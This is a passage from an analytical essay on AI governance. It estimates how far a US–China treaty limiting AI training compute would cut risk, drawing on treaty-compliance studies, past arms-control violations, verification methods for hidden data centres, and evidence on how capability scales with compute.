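It would be wrong, though, to put c − q into the chain formula in place of c. Suppose c is 0.6 and q is 0.2. The baseline risk is 10%, and the risk is 5% if the states hold back. The 10% already includes the one case in five in which they hold back voluntarily, so the risk when they race must be 11.25% (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 11.25 = 10). With the treaty in force, the risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 11.25 = 7.5%, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. The chain formula gives 3 points with 0.6 and 2 points with 0.4. The value that gives the right answer is 0.5, which is

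**v = (c − q) / (1 − q)**

or the share of would-be violations that the treaty prevents. This holds for any numbers. Since R₀ = q × r(comply) + (1 − q) × r(race), the reduction (c − q) × (r(race) − r(comply)) always equals v × (R₀ − r(comply)), which is v × e × R₀. So v belongs in the compliance link, and it equals c only if the states would never restrain themselves.

Estimating q is the hard part, because nobody can observe the same states without the treaty. Researchers instead compare members with non-members, but states choose which group they are in.

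### States that choose to join

Political scientists have argued about this problem in most detail over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%, a gap of 50 percentage points. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for differences such as economic growth and use of IMF loans, and estimated that signing made a country up to 27 points less likely to impose restrictions.

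Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed that countries change their policy before they sign. Among countries that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signature. The IMF usually presses a country to lift its restrictions before urging it to sign. Even long before signing, these countries were less restrictive than countries that never signed. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug.

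Controlling for measured differences doesn't solve this if unmeasured ones matter, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore adapted a selection model developed by the economist James Heckman. It has one equation for which countries sign, a second for how signatories behave and a third for how non-signatories behave. The model allows the unexplained part of signing to be correlated with the unexplained part of restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that unmeasured traits that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect in the standard analysis.

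Simmons replied with a co-author. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agree that countries don't sign at random, and say nobody should expect them to, because governments that don't intend to comply rarely pay the political price of joining. A treaty can keep out the unwilling and still hold members to their promise when circumstances change. They also argue that lifting restrictions in order to sign may itself be an effect of the treaty. (An AI limit could easily have the opposite effect, if companies hurried to finish large training runs before it took force.)

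Their main objections were statistical. Von Stein's model includes a variable marking the years after signature, which predicts perfectly that a country has signed, so the estimates would not converge on the right values even with unlimited data. When they changed von Stein's assumptions one at a time, removing the correction for selection raised the effect only from 13 points to about 16. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 therefore came from other choices, chiefly how the model accounts for the time since a country's last restriction. This weakens the claim about selection but doesn't support the larger estimate, because the effect in von Stein's model drops to about 2 points or less a year later, with or without the correction.

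Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that didn't sign. They followed 66 signatories from four years before signature to one year after, and looked for partners among 1,634 six-year stretches of other countries' histories. Most of these were useless for comparison, since their average estimated chance of signing was 0.02, compared with 0.43 for the signatories. To capture political will, they also checked that the pairs were alike in membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital. They found partners for between 42 and 47 signatories. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

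Matching removes only measured differences. The matched signatories also seem unusual, since about 66% of them still restricted payments in the year before they signed. The 24 points probably overstate the effect of signing on countries that had already changed their policy. The exchange leaves an estimated effect between almost nothing and about 25 points, compared with 50 from a simple comparison of members with non-members.

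### Pooling 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers much more than Article VIII. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, and his colleagues searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

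His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of the studies reported their results in enough detail to pool. The pooled analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured very different things, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance).

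The results by policy field were lopsided:

| Field | Pooled result |
| --- | --- |
| Trade and finance | consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | no significant effect |
| Human rights | no significant effect |
| Humanitarian | no significant effect |
| Maritime | no significant effect |
| Security | no significant effect |

Some treaties seemed to do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences if they don't comply. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, was associated with less child labour.

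The team also compared complaints procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement provisions in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published protocol, specified this comparison in advance. However, the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, whereas Poirier describes specific sanctions imposed by a court, committee or other legal authority, so the team may have narrowed its definition after publishing the protocol.

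For an AI treaty, the finding supports the game-theoretic argument that inspections achieve little without penalties, and so favours a design like MIRI's over Finke's, which relies mainly on reputation. But states choose whether to accept enforcement clauses, and may do so only when they already expect to comply. The clauses would then appear to cause compliance that was really due to the states' willingness.

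The review is weaker evidence against security treaties than its title suggests. A Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. A treaty that prevents 1% of violations across a million observations can easily have a higher Z-statistic than one that prevents half of them across 40. The pooled figures therefore can't be turned into a probability of compliance. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that a treaty had no effect. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or been "insufficiently studied with rigorous methods".

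The review also covered only treaties with more than two countries, so it excludes nearly all the US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits and would exclude an agreement between the US and China alone. Smaller negotiating groups did better, and Poirier gave fewer than about five countries as an example. He thought this might be another selection effect, because members of small groups may already be like-minded, which the US and China hardly are.

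The human rights result also has problems. Nearly every country except the US joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child within about ten years, so there are few non-members to compare with members. Monitors have also raised their standards over time, so a government whose conduct hasn't changed can appear to get worse after joining.

Hoffman's team found larger effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact from its signature, much smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force. They think the publicity and contact between governments during negotiations matter more than the legal obligation. That may be true, but selection would produce the same pattern. If governments sign when they have already decided to change, as many did with Article VIII, most of the change appears around the time of signature. An AI treaty that was signed but not ratified could reduce risk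 a good deal if negotiations change governments' minds, but neither the negotiations nor the treaty would have much effect if governments had already decided to change.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better comparison for an AI limit because it forbids a technology that some governments badly want. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu 2016) estimates each country's probability of ratifying in a given year, then compares members with outsiders that had been about as likely to join. A member with no interest in nuclear weapons should therefore be matched with an outsider that also had none, and contribute nothing to the estimated effect.

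CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports an estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons of 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. By these estimates, the treaty would prevent 83% of the cases that would otherwise occur in a year.

Other studies have found less evidence that the treaty works. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The weak results are a little surprising, because if countries without nuclear ambitions are more likely to join, a study that ignores their reasons for joining should exaggerate the treaty's effect. One likely explanation is that few countries have ever tried to build the bomb and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so coding a handful of cases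 differently can change a study's conclusion.

The CSIS essay doubts that statistics can settle the matter. It describes three types of member:

- countries that never wanted nuclear weapons;
- countries that did, but joined because of pressure from allies or the promise of civilian nuclear technology;
- countries that joined under one government and regretted it under the next.

The treaty restrains only the last two types, and both have reason to pretend to be the first. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching can't completely separate the types, because the data don't include governments' hidden ambitions. Their tests suggest that a missing factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, but a smaller one could still lower the 83% estimate.

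The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left out the hardest cases: the five states that could keep their weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined. The evidence is therefore mostly about whether powerful states could hold weaker ones to a promise not to acquire weapons they didn't have. An AI limit would restrain the two leading countries, and no stronger state could pressure them to comply.

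### A number for the compliance link

Three results from these studies can be restated as the share of violations prevented:

| Study | Violations without the commitment | With it | Share prevented (v) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article VIII, von Stein, after the first year | – | – | about 0 |
| Article VIII, smallest estimate that Simmons and Hopkins discuss | 24% | 11% | 54% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Fuhrmann and Lupu | 6.65% a year | 1.14% a year | 83% |

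The last figure needs converting because an AI treaty has to hold in both countries for years. If the yearly chances were independent, two states would both stay clear of nuclear weapons for ten years 80% of the time inside the treaty and 25% of the time outside it. The share of failures prevented over the decade is (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 73%. The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly rate. If each state had a 5% chance of a serious violation each year, both would comply for all ten years only 36% of the time.

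Evidence from trade doesn't help much in choosing the rate. Estimates of how much the WTO has increased trade are positive on average but vary widely. More importantly, breaking a trade rule is unlike breaking an AI limit. A forbidden tariff is public and hurts particular foreign exporters, whose government can respond with its own tariff. The gain from the tariff is modest and easy to reverse. This may be why trade treaties worked in Hoffman's review whether or not they had enforcement provisions. A secret training run, by contrast, might stay hidden for months, and a lead in AI could be impossible to reverse.

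Human rights treaties are probably too pessimistic a guide to how well an AI treaty would work. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments usually lose little and seldom retaliate. If China broke an AI limit, the US would have strong reason to respond, and vice versa. But a state might gain more from breaking a halt on AI than most governments gain from breaking a human rights treaty.

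For a strict US–China limit, 0.7 seems about the highest defensible value of v, since reaching it would require two leading powers to behave roughly like the treaty members in Fuhrmann and Lupu's data. The low end should be about 0.1, because von Stein's result and the null results on security treaties could be right. The middle value of 0.4 is a judgement. A treaty with real penalties belongs in the upper half of the range, and one that depends on reputation belongs in the lower half. In the running example, using 0.4 and leaving the other links unchanged lowers the risk reduction from 0.63 to 0.42 percentage points, with a range from about 0.1 to 0.7.

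An estimator who starts from c should adjust it for the kind of governments that sign. Governments that agree to limit AI will presumably be worried about it, and some would hold back even without a treaty. If q is 0.3 in the worlds where a treaty takes effect, a compliance estimate of 0.6 gives a v of 0.43. The adjustment is much harder for an undemanding treaty, such as one requiring companies to submit models for testing when most already do. If q is 0.8, raising c from 0.85 to 0.95 triples v from 0.25 to 0.75, and no record of past treaties is precise enough to distinguish those two compliance rates.

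## Inspections and technical estimates: whether a violation would be detected

Governments are more likely to keep to an AI limit if they expect others to notice a violation. The running example sets d, the chance that a violation is noticed, at 0.5, but nothing so far supports that number. Past violations of arms control treaties give some idea of how long states can hide them, and several recent studies estimate how well inspectors could find AI chips and check how they are being used.

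### Seven past violations

The table measures the time from the start of each violation to when other governments had firm evidence of it. In North Korea and Syria, the violation was a false declaration to inspectors.

| Violation | Years until detection | How others found out | Did detection end it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet biological weapons programme, illegal from 1975 | 14 | a defector, ten years after a suspicious anthrax outbreak | Not at once. Russia admitted it in 1992, but the US believes that some of it continues |
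| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment, from about 1982 | 9 | inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, helped by a defector | Yes, but only because Iraq had lost a war |
| North Korea's plutonium declaration, 1992 | under 1 | laboratory tests on inspectors' samples | For a time. Production stopped from 1994 to 2002 |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, from about 1979 | 4 | US satellites | Yes, but six years later |
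| Libya's secret centrifuge purchases, from 1997 | 6 | spies in the supplier network and a seized ship | Yes, within months |
| Syria's chemical weapons declaration, 2013 | about 1 | inspectors' samples and interviews | No. Syrian forces used sarin in 2017 |
| Russian missile that broke the INF Treaty, first tested about 2008 | 3 | US intelligence on test flights | No. Russia denied the violation and deployed the missile |

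The median time to detection is four years. A constant 16% chance of detection each year would produce that median and give an 82% chance over ten years, so d means little without a stated time period. The record probably overstates how well inspectors detect violations, because it omits those that stayed secret. But detection under an AI treaty could also be better than the record, since some of these treaties had weak inspections or none.

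Inspectors were best at detecting violations when they were already in the country and could take samples. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it all in a single batch. Within months, inspectors knew from swabs of its equipment that there had been several batches. In Iraq, inspectors visited the main nuclear site about twice a year through the 1980s but checked only the material Iraq had declared, so they missed the enrichment work elsewhere on the same site. An AI treaty that let inspectors count chips only in declared data centres would have the same weakness.

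The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. The US accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and some Western scientists believed them. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected.

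Governments have also been sure of violations that didn't exist. The US and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq had abandoned in the 1990s. In 1998 US officials suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but American inspectors who visited the next year found an empty tunnel.

### Finding a hidden data centre

An AI treaty would need inspectors to find undeclared chips as well as monitor declared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare these tasks and expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as a treaty's limits get lower. Barten also helped write the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

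New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden project would have to rely on chips that already existed when the treaty began, so inspectors would need to do the full search only once.

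Investigators looking for a hidden cluster would start with a fairly good list of chip owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, and they take that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has matched just 15% of the chips to particular buildings, but it looked only for the largest sites.

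An undisguised data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, should show up in satellite images. In one test, a program for spotting data centres from above found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites look more like other buildings and are far more common, with an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts worldwide, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

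Disguise makes sites of every size harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that the effect of deliberate concealment is largely unstudied.

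MIRI is more confident. It argues that audits of chip suppliers, satellite images, power records, inspections and whistleblowers would together make it hard for a state to hide a large project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep secret a training operation spread over several sites. For large projects, the two positions may be similar. But MIRI's draft agreement covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 1/600 the size of the sites that satellites reliably find. At that size, the treaty would depend almost entirely on chip tracking and whistleblowers.

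How long inspectors have to find a hidden site depends on the treaty's limit on training. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about three days to exceed the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft allows for a training run. Two other proposals ban training only above 10^27 operations, which would take the same site about eight years to reach, or a site with 100,000 H100s nine and a half months. Inspectors would therefore have to find the site before it starts work if the limit is low, but could have years if it is high. However, a high limit also permits more dangerous training, and the amount of computation needed for a given capability keeps falling.

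The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before a deal with the US takes effect, could divert chips amounting to 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without the US getting unambiguous evidence, even if the US carried out its own policies well. The group's *AI 2040* scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, before any allowance for the chance of later detection. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the scenario, quotes the estimate.

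That estimate is a judgement, and members of the team had different intuitions about it, according to the post. But 1.5 million chips would be far more than the number Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to hide today. The two estimates could both be right, because a project doesn't have to keep all its chips in one place and the stock of chips in 2029 would be much larger. The one-year head start may be too short, however. If negotiations took about four years, as past agreements suggest, a government that intended to cheat would have four years to prepare. Chip tracking would therefore be more useful if it began before the negotiations than if the treaty introduced it.

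### Which mechanisms exist today

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to check what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, released in June 2025 but dated November 2024, gives rough lead times for the main methods:

| Method | What it checks | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower channels and staff interviews | almost any claim about a project | under 1 year |
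| Register of chips and their owners | where chips should be | under 1 year |
| Inspectors who visit data centres and count chips | whether declared chips are there | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | whether chips go missing | under 2 years |
| Power and network sensors, with brief access to code | whether chips are training a model | under 2 years |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | what each chip is doing | 1–3 years |
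| Chips that prove their location by signal timing | where chips are | 2–4 years |
| New chips with strong built-in security | what each chip is doing | 2–5 years |
| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | nothing; they make violations impractical | at least 2 years, plus mass production |

The methods in the top three rows need political consent more than new technology. Most of the others need years of research before anyone could use them, and that research won't start until someone funds it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that the US government set up a consortium with industry to build verification prototypes, hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre. This list gives a fair idea of how much remains to be built.

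Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. For example, with only small changes to existing equipment, operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips that exchange data quickly within the group but slowly with the rest of the world. The slow connections would be enough for answering users' questions but not for a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors could check the wiring and leave cameras behind without seeing the code. However, the restriction would also block some permitted work, such as generating video.

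Another method is to keep a log of everything the chips do and have inspectors re-run a random sample of the entries. If 5% of the entries are false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the sample can reveal false entries only for chips that are in the log, and the re-run has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets. Nobody has built such a data centre for AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that with serious effort states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, using a shared data centre and special-purpose monitoring hardware. It is much less optimistic about rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the obstacles are political.

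The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines such methods into six layers:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

According to the paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been peer reviewed, any one layer could verify compliance alone if it were fully built. The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

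Using several layers of detection helps a lot if they fail independently. If each has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, three layers would catch it 66% of the time and six would catch it 88% of the time. But a small project with loyal staff would evade whistleblowers, interviews and spies together. Suppose half of all projects are leaky, so that each layer catches them 55% of the time, and half are tight, so that each layer catches them 5% of the time. Each layer still catches 30% of violations on average, but three layers together now catch only 53% and six catch 63%. Assuming independence repeats the mistake of multiplying average links, except that here it makes detection look too likely.

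### Finding forbidden research

Some treaties would restrict research as well as computation, because better algorithms would let a smaller site train a dangerous model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with research restrictions. Eight target covert projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves, five check how declared chips are used, and three try to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher notes that five of the 28, such as public statements by leaders that violations are serious crimes, are not really verification.

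Whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees would be easy to start, though the statements would do little against a capable adversary. Checking how chips are used needs the most research, while some other methods have close precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI companies could host resident auditors in the same way.

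Research is harder to detect than training because it can be done with far fewer chips. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so serious researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. The small number of people able to advance the frontier, probably only tens of thousands, also helps inspectors. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

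The Soviet biological programme suggests that insiders rarely expose secret projects. Its civilian arm employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and ran for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, which is about one defector per half a million person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 500 staff would produce a defector about once every thousand years. The rate for an AI project would probably be higher, since Soviet citizens could rarely travel, many employees knew little about the weapons and nobody offered a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But even a rate 100 times the Soviet one would give only about a 10% chance of a defector each year.

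Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips but few human experts, so whistleblowers and interviews, the methods closest to ready today, would detect less. For this reason, he considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

### What several quiet years prove

Suppose the parties think there is a 20% chance that one of them is running a covert project, and that inspectors would find such a project with 50% probability each year. Three years pass and the inspectors find nothing. If there is a project, the chance of three quiet years is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If there is no project, quiet years are certain, leaving aside false alarms. The probability of a covert project is now

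**(0.2 × 0.125) / (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8) = 0.025 / 0.825 = 3%**

So three quiet years should reassure everyone a good deal. But the calculation assumes that inspectors miss projects through bad luck, and would find any project if they kept looking. Suppose instead that half of all violators can never be seen with the available methods, and that inspectors always find the rest in the first year. The answer is then

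**(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.9 = 11%**

and it stays at 11% however long the inspectors go on looking.

| Quiet years | Every violator has a 50% yearly chance of detection | Half are invisible, the rest always found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 11% |

After one year the two assumptions give the same answer, because inspectors find half of the violators either way. They differ only later, when governments are deciding whether to trust the treaty enough to extend it. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for AI, at least for projects that stay small, because small sites are much harder to find. More years of the same inspections would then add almost no information, and the parties would need a new method. If a new method could find 40% of the violators that the earlier inspections could not, and it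 still found none, the probability of a violation would fall from 11% to 7%.

Even the optimistic version is less reassuring if detection is slower or if a party can start cheating later. At the 16% yearly detection rate in the historical table, three years without a detection only lower the probability of a covert project from 20% to 13%. If an honest party has a 5% chance each year of starting a covert project, and a project has a 50% chance each year of being detected, the probability of an undetected project levels off at about 5%, however likely the parties first thought cheating was.

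Nobody can calculate how much of this remaining doubt is acceptable. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the US wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and that neither came from a seismologist. According to the article, the designers of AI limits will face the same choice. A government that insists on near-certainty may end up with no treaty, and so with much less information about the other side's data centres than imperfect inspections would have given it.

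### From detection to response

The estimates for AI mostly stop at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to others, and the study with the lead times also leaves out enforcement.

Early evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose that one of 1,000 large data centres is a covert site, and that a remote method flags 90% of covert sites but also 5% of innocent ones. It would flag about 50 innocent sites, so the chance that any flagged site is the covert one would be under 2%. Governments would have to follow up with inspections. Under the nuclear test ban, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), inspectors could visit a place where remote sensors had picked up a suspicious event. But governments may not use a right to inspect. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member state, and Scher notes that none has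 ever done so.

Even good evidence has often produced a slow response. The US raised the Russian missile with Moscow in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014, named the missile in 2017 and left the treaty in 2019, about eight years after its first serious concerns. Governments are reluctant to reveal how they know something, which makes it harder to persuade allies. They also have other interests to protect, and after Pasechnik's defection Britain and the US pressed Gorbachev about the biological programme in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken him. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Libya gave up its programme within months, but it was already in talks with Britain and the US and wanted an end to sanctions.

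An AI violation would leave much less time to respond than these cases did. The hidden site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^27 operations in nine and a half months. With a 50% yearly chance of detection, spread evenly over time, inspectors would have a 42% chance of finding it before then. If governments then needed six months to agree on the evidence and act, inspectors would have to find the site in the first three and a half months, and they would have only an 18% chance of doing so. Cutting the response to one month would raise that chance to 39%, about the same gain as making inspectors more than twice as good at finding sites. Governments could shorten the response at little expense by agreeing in advance what counts as sufficient evidence, who decides, and which penalties follow automatically.

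If violations found too late count as undetected, d between 0.2 and 0.5 seems defensible for a strict US–China limit on training. The upper end requires inspectors already in place, chip tracking that began years earlier and a response agreed in advance. In the running example, lowering d from 0.5 to 0.2 with compliance unchanged cuts the risk reduction from 0.72 to 0.62 percentage points. The loss would be larger if governments also cheated more because they expected a slow response.

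## Measurements of AI systems: whether limiting training compute limits risk

Even if every party complies with a limit on AI, risk falls only if the limited activity is what makes AI dangerous. In the running example, effectiveness (the share of the baseline risk that disappears under full compliance) is 0.5, another invented number. Most proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, so the true value depends largely on how closely danger tracks training compute.

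### Why proposals count operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will use from the number of chips and the length of the run. Inspectors can check the estimate because the chips are specialised and expensive, and very few companies make them.

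Training is also easier to control than use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on only a few. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, argues that a treaty should stop developers from training dangerous models, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

The MIRI draft sets these thresholds:

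| Operations | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers submit their code, data and compute estimate, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Above 10^23 in further training of an existing model | Banned |

The draft's main limit on training compute is below what companies have already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those published models but could prevent large modifications to them, so the draft also limits their further training.

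Since better methods can make up for less compute, the draft also restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise get around the thresholds;
- the manufacture of AI chips;
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs.

A technical body would decide which of this research to allow under monitoring and which to ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

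Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations and regulating those above 10^21. The parties would also have banned human-level AI, however little compute it used, and met every year to review the main threshold, because Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time. The treaty would not have banned algorithmic research. It also counted only 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft's timing estimates assume 8-bit ones, so a company could have argued that an 8-bit training run didn't count.

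Both proposals use 10^24 operations, but that much compute could train a more capable model in 2025 than in 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 10^24 operations in 2025 achieve what took 9 × 10^24 in 2023. If it falls tenfold a year, they achieve what took 10^26.

### The effectiveness formula

Effectiveness is easier to estimate in three parts:

**e = share of risk × cut in the activity × (1 − displacement)**

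- The share of risk is the part of the baseline risk that runs through the restricted activity, here large training runs.
- The cut is how much of that activity stops worldwide when the parties comply. It can be less than 100% because of exemptions and states that never joined.
- Displacement is the fraction of the removed risk that comes back through activities, states or methods that the agreement doesn't restrict.

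Suppose 70% of the risk comes from models that would need large training runs, the agreement stops 80% of those runs, and 40% of the removed risk returns through smaller runs and heavier use of old models. Effectiveness is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34. Using 0.34 instead of 0.5 lowers the risk reduction in the running example from 0.63 to 0.42 percentage points.

Displacement could exceed 1 if a ban drove AI development into secret projects with much worse safety practices. The ban would then add more risk than it removed, and its effectiveness would be negative.

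### How closely capability follows compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from 38 tests into one capability score. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, it compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data. Within each of three such families, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and ten times more compute adds 0.39 on average. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 a year, so a tenfold cut in compute would lower the score by about as much as the best models gain in eight months.

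That average comes from only 12 models, and the gain from ten times as much compute varies from 0.28 to 0.46 between families. The score does seem to measure something real, though, because it closely tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

Training compute predicts capability less well when companies use different methods. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap as large as a typical year of progress. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than their rivals.

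GPT-5's advantage came mostly from post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Companies once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, could produce "reasoning" models that work through problems at length. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the old methods would need $20 million and $2 million with the new ones.

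This could matter for the MIRI draft's limit on further training. If a published model took 10^25 operations to train, post-training at 1% of that would use 10^23, which is at the limit. Inspectors would still have to approve the run and could refuse if it used new techniques.

Epoch AI expected companies to return to larger training runs because post-training couldn't keep using so little compute. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would require a larger total compute budget. A limit on total training compute would then restrict reasoning models too.

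Reasoning models can also do better if they run for longer on each problem, which a training limit doesn't restrict. Barnett notes that if this requires a lot of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But the gains from reasoning could be large. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, reasoning models were as big an improvement on some tests as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

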